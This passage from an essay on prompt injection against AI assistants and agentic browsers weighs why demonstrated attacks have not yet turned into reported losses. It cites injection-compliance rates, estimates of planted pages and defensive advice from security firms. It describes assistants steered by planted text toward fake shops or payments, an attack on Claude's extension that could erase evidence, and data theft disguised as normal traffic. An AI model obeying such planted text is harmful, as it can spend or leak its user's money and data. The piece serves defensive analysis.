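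ChatGPT led people towards fake shops, and Comet paid one, though no person in either account is known to have paid. These were different products at different times, but a product that did both could lose its user's money without any planted text.

### Why demonstrations may not turn into losses

None of these surveys and security reports set out to count victims, and none names a person who lost money because an assistant obeyed text on a web page. Such losses may be rare or just hard to see, and the evidence bears on four possible reasons why.

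One possible explanation for the lack of thefts is that few people have given an assistant enough power to lose much. A report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email and 33% to their browser, but only 20% to financial accounts. TechRadar doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all consumers or only of those who use agents. Even 20% would be a lot of people, but payment is newer, and ChatGPT Wallet is still open only to some American subscribers. Low use is therefore a good explanation for the lack of stolen money, but it doesn't explain the lack of stolen email well.

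Defences probably help as well. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Brave's Shivan Kaul Sahib, who has reason to be critical, says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI built several of his team's recommendations into Atlas.

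As a rough estimate, an assistant that reads 10,000 random pages a year has about an 8% chance of encountering planted text, given one planted page in 124,000. A million such assistants would encounter about 80,000 injections a year, and at a compliance rate of 1% about 800 would work. Most of those would produce a page of random numbers or something equally harmless. On this estimate, the public web as the surveys found it would cause regular minor nuisance but not MacWright's disaster. The estimate fails if attackers concentrate on the pages that shopping assistants read, or send their text by email.

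Attackers may also have better options than prompt injection. Google says the injections it found were of low quality because injections used to be difficult and an assistant that obeyed one often couldn't complete the harmful action. The malicious extensions fit this explanation well, because they steal the same information without depending on a model's mistake. But Google expects more attacks, since injection becomes more rewarding as assistants gain the ability to make payments and easier as criminals automate their work.

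Poor reporting is the hardest explanation to test. If a planted instruction made Ana's assistant order the wrong thing or forward a password reset code, she would see an odd purchase or a locked account but have no reason to suspect a review she never read. LayerX's attack on Claude's extension could also erase the evidence, and O'Reilly says that data leaving through a hijacked OpenClaw would look like normal traffic. The provider may have a record of what the assistant read, but it has little reason to publish embarrassing cases.

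I think low use and easier targets explain most of what can be seen so far. Both will matter less each year. Defences have improved a good deal, but crude text on public pages hasn't tested them hard. Poor reporting could hide many small losses but is less likely to hide a large one, since thousands of customers making the same complaint in the same week would attract notice even if none of them knew the cause.

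### The scams that assistants stop

Estimating the net harm from assistants would require subtracting the harm they prevent, and that figure is missing too. OpenAI counts 15 million scam checks a month. If one in a thousand stopped somebody from paying a scammer (an invented rate), that would be 15,000 people a month, which may well be more than assistants have harmed. The number could be much lower if most people who ask were already suspicious.

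### Advice to organisations and users

The Washington researchers told people to avoid AI browsers for now, and other experts have offered advice for those who use them anyway. IANS, which advises companies on security, treats an assistant as a new kind of privileged user. Its experts want companies to give each assistant only the access it needs, strictly limit what it trusts, and monitor its behavior. LayerX asks the makers of AI browsers to require the user's approval before an assistant reads from a logged-in account, and to raise an alarm when a page tells the assistant that the usual rules no longer apply.

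A company with a security team can do much of this. Someone at home can decline to connect an account but has no way to monitor what an assistant does. James Wilson, enterprise technology editor of the security programme *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't run an assistant like OpenClaw without putting it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) on an isolated network with strict limits on its traffic. Wilson, who describes himself as relatively skilled, thinks many other people simply install it on their laptops.
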